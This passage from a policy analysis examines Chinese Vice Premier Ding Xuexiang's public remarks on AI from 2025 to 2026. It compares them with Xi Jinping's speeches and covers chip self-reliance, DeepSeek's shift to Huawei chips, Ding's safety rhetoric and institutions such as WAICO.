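The case for the policy starts with the risk of relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (GBH, 2025) reports that American officials have argued that selling China good but not cutting-edge chips would keep it dependent on US technology and weaken its drive for independence. If they are right, a government that wants independence should refuse those chips. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US also moved to restrict Chinese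 companies' remote use of American chips in overseas data centres. This created a serious problem for any lab that had planned to rely on rented Nvidia chips.

Scarcity can also force companies to do work they would otherwise put off. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's own programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's is slow and expensive. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei, according to The Next Web, and its V4 models, released in April 2026, ran on the newest Ascend chips from the first day. DeepSeek had reportedly tried and failed to use Chinese chips the year before. American Affairs describes the same effect among Chinese chip-equipment makers, which found few buyers in China until export controls left factories with little choice. It forecasts that by 2028 new Chinese chip factories will be able to use domestic equipment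 for half their tools.

DeepSeek's progress shows that the switch is possible, but not yet that it is worthwhile. Training a new model is harder than serving a finished one to users, because developers must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Two people told The Information that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for it as early as the last quarter of 2026 (*DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). A leading model trained on those chips would be much better evidence for Ding's policy than any available so far. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

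## What Ding has said about AI, and to whom

Ding has spoken much more mildly about AI in public than in the private warning to opponents of domestic chips that the Wall Street Journal reported. His main public remarks come from five occasions since January 2025. He mostly repeats positions that Xi or an official document has already set out, and in September 2026 he did so almost word for word. Analysts disagree most about his most original remarks, which he made at Davos in 2025.

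| Date | Occasion | Main audience | On self-reliance | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Foreign business and political leaders | Nothing | Working brakes, "disorderly competition", a central role for the UN |
| 29 April 2026 | Digital China Summit, Fuzhou | Mostly Chinese officials and companies | First of five points | Last of five points |
| 9 July 2026 | Assemblies of the two national academies, Beijing | Chinese scientists | Main theme, for science as a whole | Nothing |
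| 3 September 2026 | Eastern Economic Forum, Russia | Russian and other foreign leaders | Nothing | Second of four points |
| 13 October 2026 | Meeting with a Tsinghua University advisory board, Beijing | Foreign executives and business school deans | Nothing | Good governance and "common security" |

### Davos

In his prepared speech at Davos, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), Ding mostly defended free trade and the United Nations and said little about AI. Under the third of four headings, he described AI as an opportunity, alongside quantum technology and biomedicine. He also warned that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was widening, and called for helping developing countries build the infrastructure. The speech has no passage on the risks of AI.

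Ding made his safety remarks afterwards, in reply to Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, as Cao (2025) reported in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) gives an official summary. Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brakes work. He promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He added that if countries fell into disorderly competition, it would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. He wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and cited its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

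Ding's answer probably carries only slightly less weight than a prepared text, because a guest of his rank is unlikely to face surprise questions and Chinese diplomats published the summary a day later.

Most of the answer was familiar. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023, already included the principle of giving development and security equal weight, and referred to risks that are hard to foresee. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) reprints the initiative. In August 2024, Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing.

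*AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that Premier Li Qiang had also stressed the subject at Davos in 2024. But it says that before Ding's answer, no one had used either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" for international rivalry in AI.

### Two speeches at home

Fifteen months later, Ding told the opening ceremony of the Digital China Summit that China's AI sector must forge its own path to withstand outside pressure and suppression, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). He then called for wider use of AI in the economy, closer coordination across the industry, and international cooperation on computing power, data and talent. He ended by calling for stronger regulation so that AI would always serve people and remain under their control.

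Trivium China summarized the speech as a plan to build Chinese AI technology "at all costs", quoting Ding's call for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies". That captures his first point well but exaggerates the speech as a whole. Ding did not say how much China should give up for independence, and his call for foreign cooperation on computing power suggests he did not want to do without foreigners entirely. He did not explain how the two aims fit together.

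Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official account of a study session Xi led a year earlier, covers all five subjects. The session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. Xi called for Chinese control over advanced chips and basic software, AI led by practical applications, and innovation that joins companies, universities and users. He also wanted international cooperation and systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Ding's speech was blunter about foreign "suppression", a word absent from the account of Xi's session. China had faced another year of American chip controls by the time Ding spoke, so the sharper tone needn't reflect a personal view.

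In July 2026 Ding spoke to the academies of sciences and engineering. Xinhua's Chinese readout has only one sentence on AI, in which Ding says scientists should use it to change how research is done and speed up discoveries. Xi had asked for the same thing in April 2025, and also called it a "paradigm shift".

The Chinese readout shows Ding's view of his task more clearly than the English one. In it, he tells the scientists to study Xi's important speech and carry out the party leadership's decisions on science. In Xinhua's English version, he calls for implementing "the country's sci-tech policies", with no mention of Xi. Xi gave the speech at the same gathering, a joint event that also included the national science awards, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*.

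### Ding's four points and Xi's

On 3 September 2026 Ding presented four Chinese positions on AI at the Eastern Economic Forum, an annual business and political gathering in Russia's Far East. The fullest account is *丁薛祥：確保人工智能始終能夠處於人類的掌控之中至關重要* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. Seven weeks earlier, Xi had also made four points in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the official English version, *Full text* (2026).

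| Ding in September | Xi in July |
|---|---|
| Development: AI is a "new engine" for the world economy and an "accelerator" for the shift to new sources of growth | The same two images, in his first point |
| Safety: prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control | The same aims in his second point, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Shared benefit: close the digital divide and avoid a new "historical injustice" | The same phrase, in his fourth point |
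| Joint governance: practise true multilateralism, with a key role for the UN | Also in his fourth point |
| No equivalent | Third point: protect the diversity of civilisations |

In Chinese, Ding's sentence about the engine and the accelerator is nearly identical to Xi's, which CCTV's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) quotes as one of the memorable images of Xi's speech. Ding said "development" where Xi said "growth", and added a few spoken fillers. He also copied Xi's description of AI as the product of humanity's collective wisdom.

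Three of Xi's points do not appear in Sputnik's account of Ding's remarks. Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", meaning roughly those within AI systems and those that follow from their use. He urged countries to refine their measures against loss of control. He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security, an obvious reference to American export controls. Ding may have been short of time, or Sputnik may have cut these points. Either way, the leadership's most detailed public thinking on AI risk is in Xi's speech rather than Ding's.

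In October Ding met the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, chaired by Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that they focused on how to develop and govern AI. Ding invited the members to support and take part in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had just set up in Shanghai with 29 founding states. He didn't explain what a foreign company could do for an organisation of governments. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he said the purpose was to promote "common prosperity" and safeguard "common security". CCTV's Chinese report on the conference shows that both phrases also come from Xi's July speech.

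### Does he change his message abroad?

Ding calls for self-reliance when speaking to Chinese audiences, but none of the accounts of his AI remarks to foreign audiences mentions it. The audience seems to matter more than the place, since he met one of those foreign audiences, the Tsinghua board, in Beijing. The pattern is less clear for his remarks on safety.

Ding has raised AI safety at home as well as abroad. He told the Fuzhou summit that AI must remain under human control, a demand he repeated in Russia four months later, and he also raised security on his tour of data centres in May. Of these domestic appearances, only his speech to the academies left safety out, and there he was discussing AI as a tool for scientists. He does give safety more attention abroad. It was the main subject of his answer at Davos and came second in his list in Russia, but last in Fuzhou.

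On all five occasions, state media or Chinese diplomats identified Ding as vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee, never as director of the CSTC. Their only known uses of the commission title were at national science conferences. Xinhua's English readouts of his speeches there in January 2025 and January 2026 do not mention AI, but they are short, so he may have discussed it without Xinhua reporting it.

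Ding is not known to have spoken publicly about AI in the commission's name, even when he addressed the academies' scientists. He was therefore not officially speaking for the commission at Davos, though some foreign analysts introduce his remarks there as those of China's top technology official.

### Whose line is it?

An idea that Ding voiced first and that Xi or a policy document later took up would be evidence that Ding sets policy in public. The best candidates are "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition", but neither appears in the account of Xi's Politburo session three months after Davos or in Xi's Shanghai speech the following year. Xi did tell the Shanghai audience that AI should gallop "with both speed and stability", like a fine horse. That resembles Ding's image of a car with good brakes, but both illustrate the balance between development and security in the 2023 initiative.

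Other leaders use the same set phrases. Speaking to Asia-Pacific ministers six days after Xi's speech, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing promised to advance "technological innovation, industrial development and application scenarios" and to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", according to Xinhua's *China stands ready to deepen digital, AI practical cooperation with all parties* (2026). Xi had used both lists in Shanghai, and the second at the Politburo session too. Zhang ranks below Ding and has a different portfolio, so the shared wording has little to do with Ding's responsibility for science.

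Ding's warnings aren't unusually strong either. Li Qiang gave a starker one in June 2026 than anything Ding is known to have said since Davos. Li told a conference in Dalian that the risks of "technological runaway" had become more pronounced and that the consequences could be severe if governance fell behind, according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026).

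In public, Ding repeats the official line on AI, but that doesn't establish who writes it. Chinese leaders rarely speak ahead of Xi on important subjects, and officials who had drafted a policy would still wait for him to announce it. Ding's commission or the NDRC could have supplied much of Xi's material on AI without any visible difference in the published speeches.

### Concern or diplomacy?

Concordia AI makes the best case that the Davos remarks show real worry. It argues that senior officials have rarely called a particular risk a "gray rhino", and that when they did so about finance, government action tended to accompany the warning. It concludes that Ding's wording showed "a heightened sense of concern". Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, took up the comparison with brakes in *China is taking AI safety seriously*, an opinion article in AI Safety in China for Americans who think that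 China doesn't care about safety. He argues that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for speed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute that wants international limits on AI, counts the remarks among signs that China may be willing to coordinate.

These three readings are less independent than they look. Two come from the same organisation, and all three come from people who hope for international cooperation on safety. Those people have good reason to pick out the most encouraging sentences, though that doesn't make their readings wrong.

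Trivium China read the speech as more ordinary. Its note, *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), took the unspoken message to be that "China is not the US". The setting supports this reading, since Ding spoke the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to an audience worried about trade wars. His "gray rhino" was competition between countries, which Beijing blames largely on Washington, rather than AI escaping human control. He also assured his listeners that China already had "robust" rules and was confident of managing the technology, which suggests that he wasn't trying to raise the alarm.

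Singer, Elmgren and Guest, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), accept that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety, but find that promoting innovation has been the more immediate priority. Sheehan similarly described the growing concern as linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

Analysts had the same argument about Xi's Shanghai speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, but she doubted that it showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought Beijing was taking safety more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier, but left open whether the shift was "strategic or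 opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expected tighter rules, including more testing before release.

Ding's remarks at Davos could reflect both concern and diplomacy, since a government worried about AI would also have reason to make its rivals look reckless. The remarks are consistent with the leadership being worried, but they are weak evidence of it on their own. Xi's call for monitoring and emergency systems at the Politburo session is better evidence, because he was instructing Chinese officials rather than trying to win over foreigners.

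### What followed the remarks

Two official steps on AI safety came soon after Davos. On 25 February 2025 the government released a national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo session that treated AI risks as part of public security. Concordia traces both to a decision by the party's Central Committee in July 2024, six months before Ding spoke. The emergency plan replaced one from 2005, and Ding's answer to Klaus Schwab is unlikely to have led officials to add AI in the five weeks after Davos.

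In March 2025, the NDRC's annual work report included "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications", its first explicit mention of the subject, according to Concordia. The NDRC is in Ding's portfolio, so he may have influenced the wording. It also announced a venture fund for new technologies, which Concordia expected to focus on development. No public budget for AI safety is known to have followed any of Ding's speeches.

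In February 2025, three weeks after Davos, leading universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, although an NDRC official had confirmed that the government backed it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government did so mainly to take part in global discussions, but they suggest that the experts behind the association may be influencing Xi's thinking.

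The most substantial new institution is WAICO. Countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO only partly fits Ding's appeals for international governance, because at Davos he wanted the UN to have the central role, and WAICO is a separate organisation that China proposed and hosts. Schaefer describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. In Shanghai, Xi presented it as China's answer to developing countries' needs and announced 5,000 training places for them over five years. Ding's known involvement came three months later, when he invited Cook and the other board members to support it.
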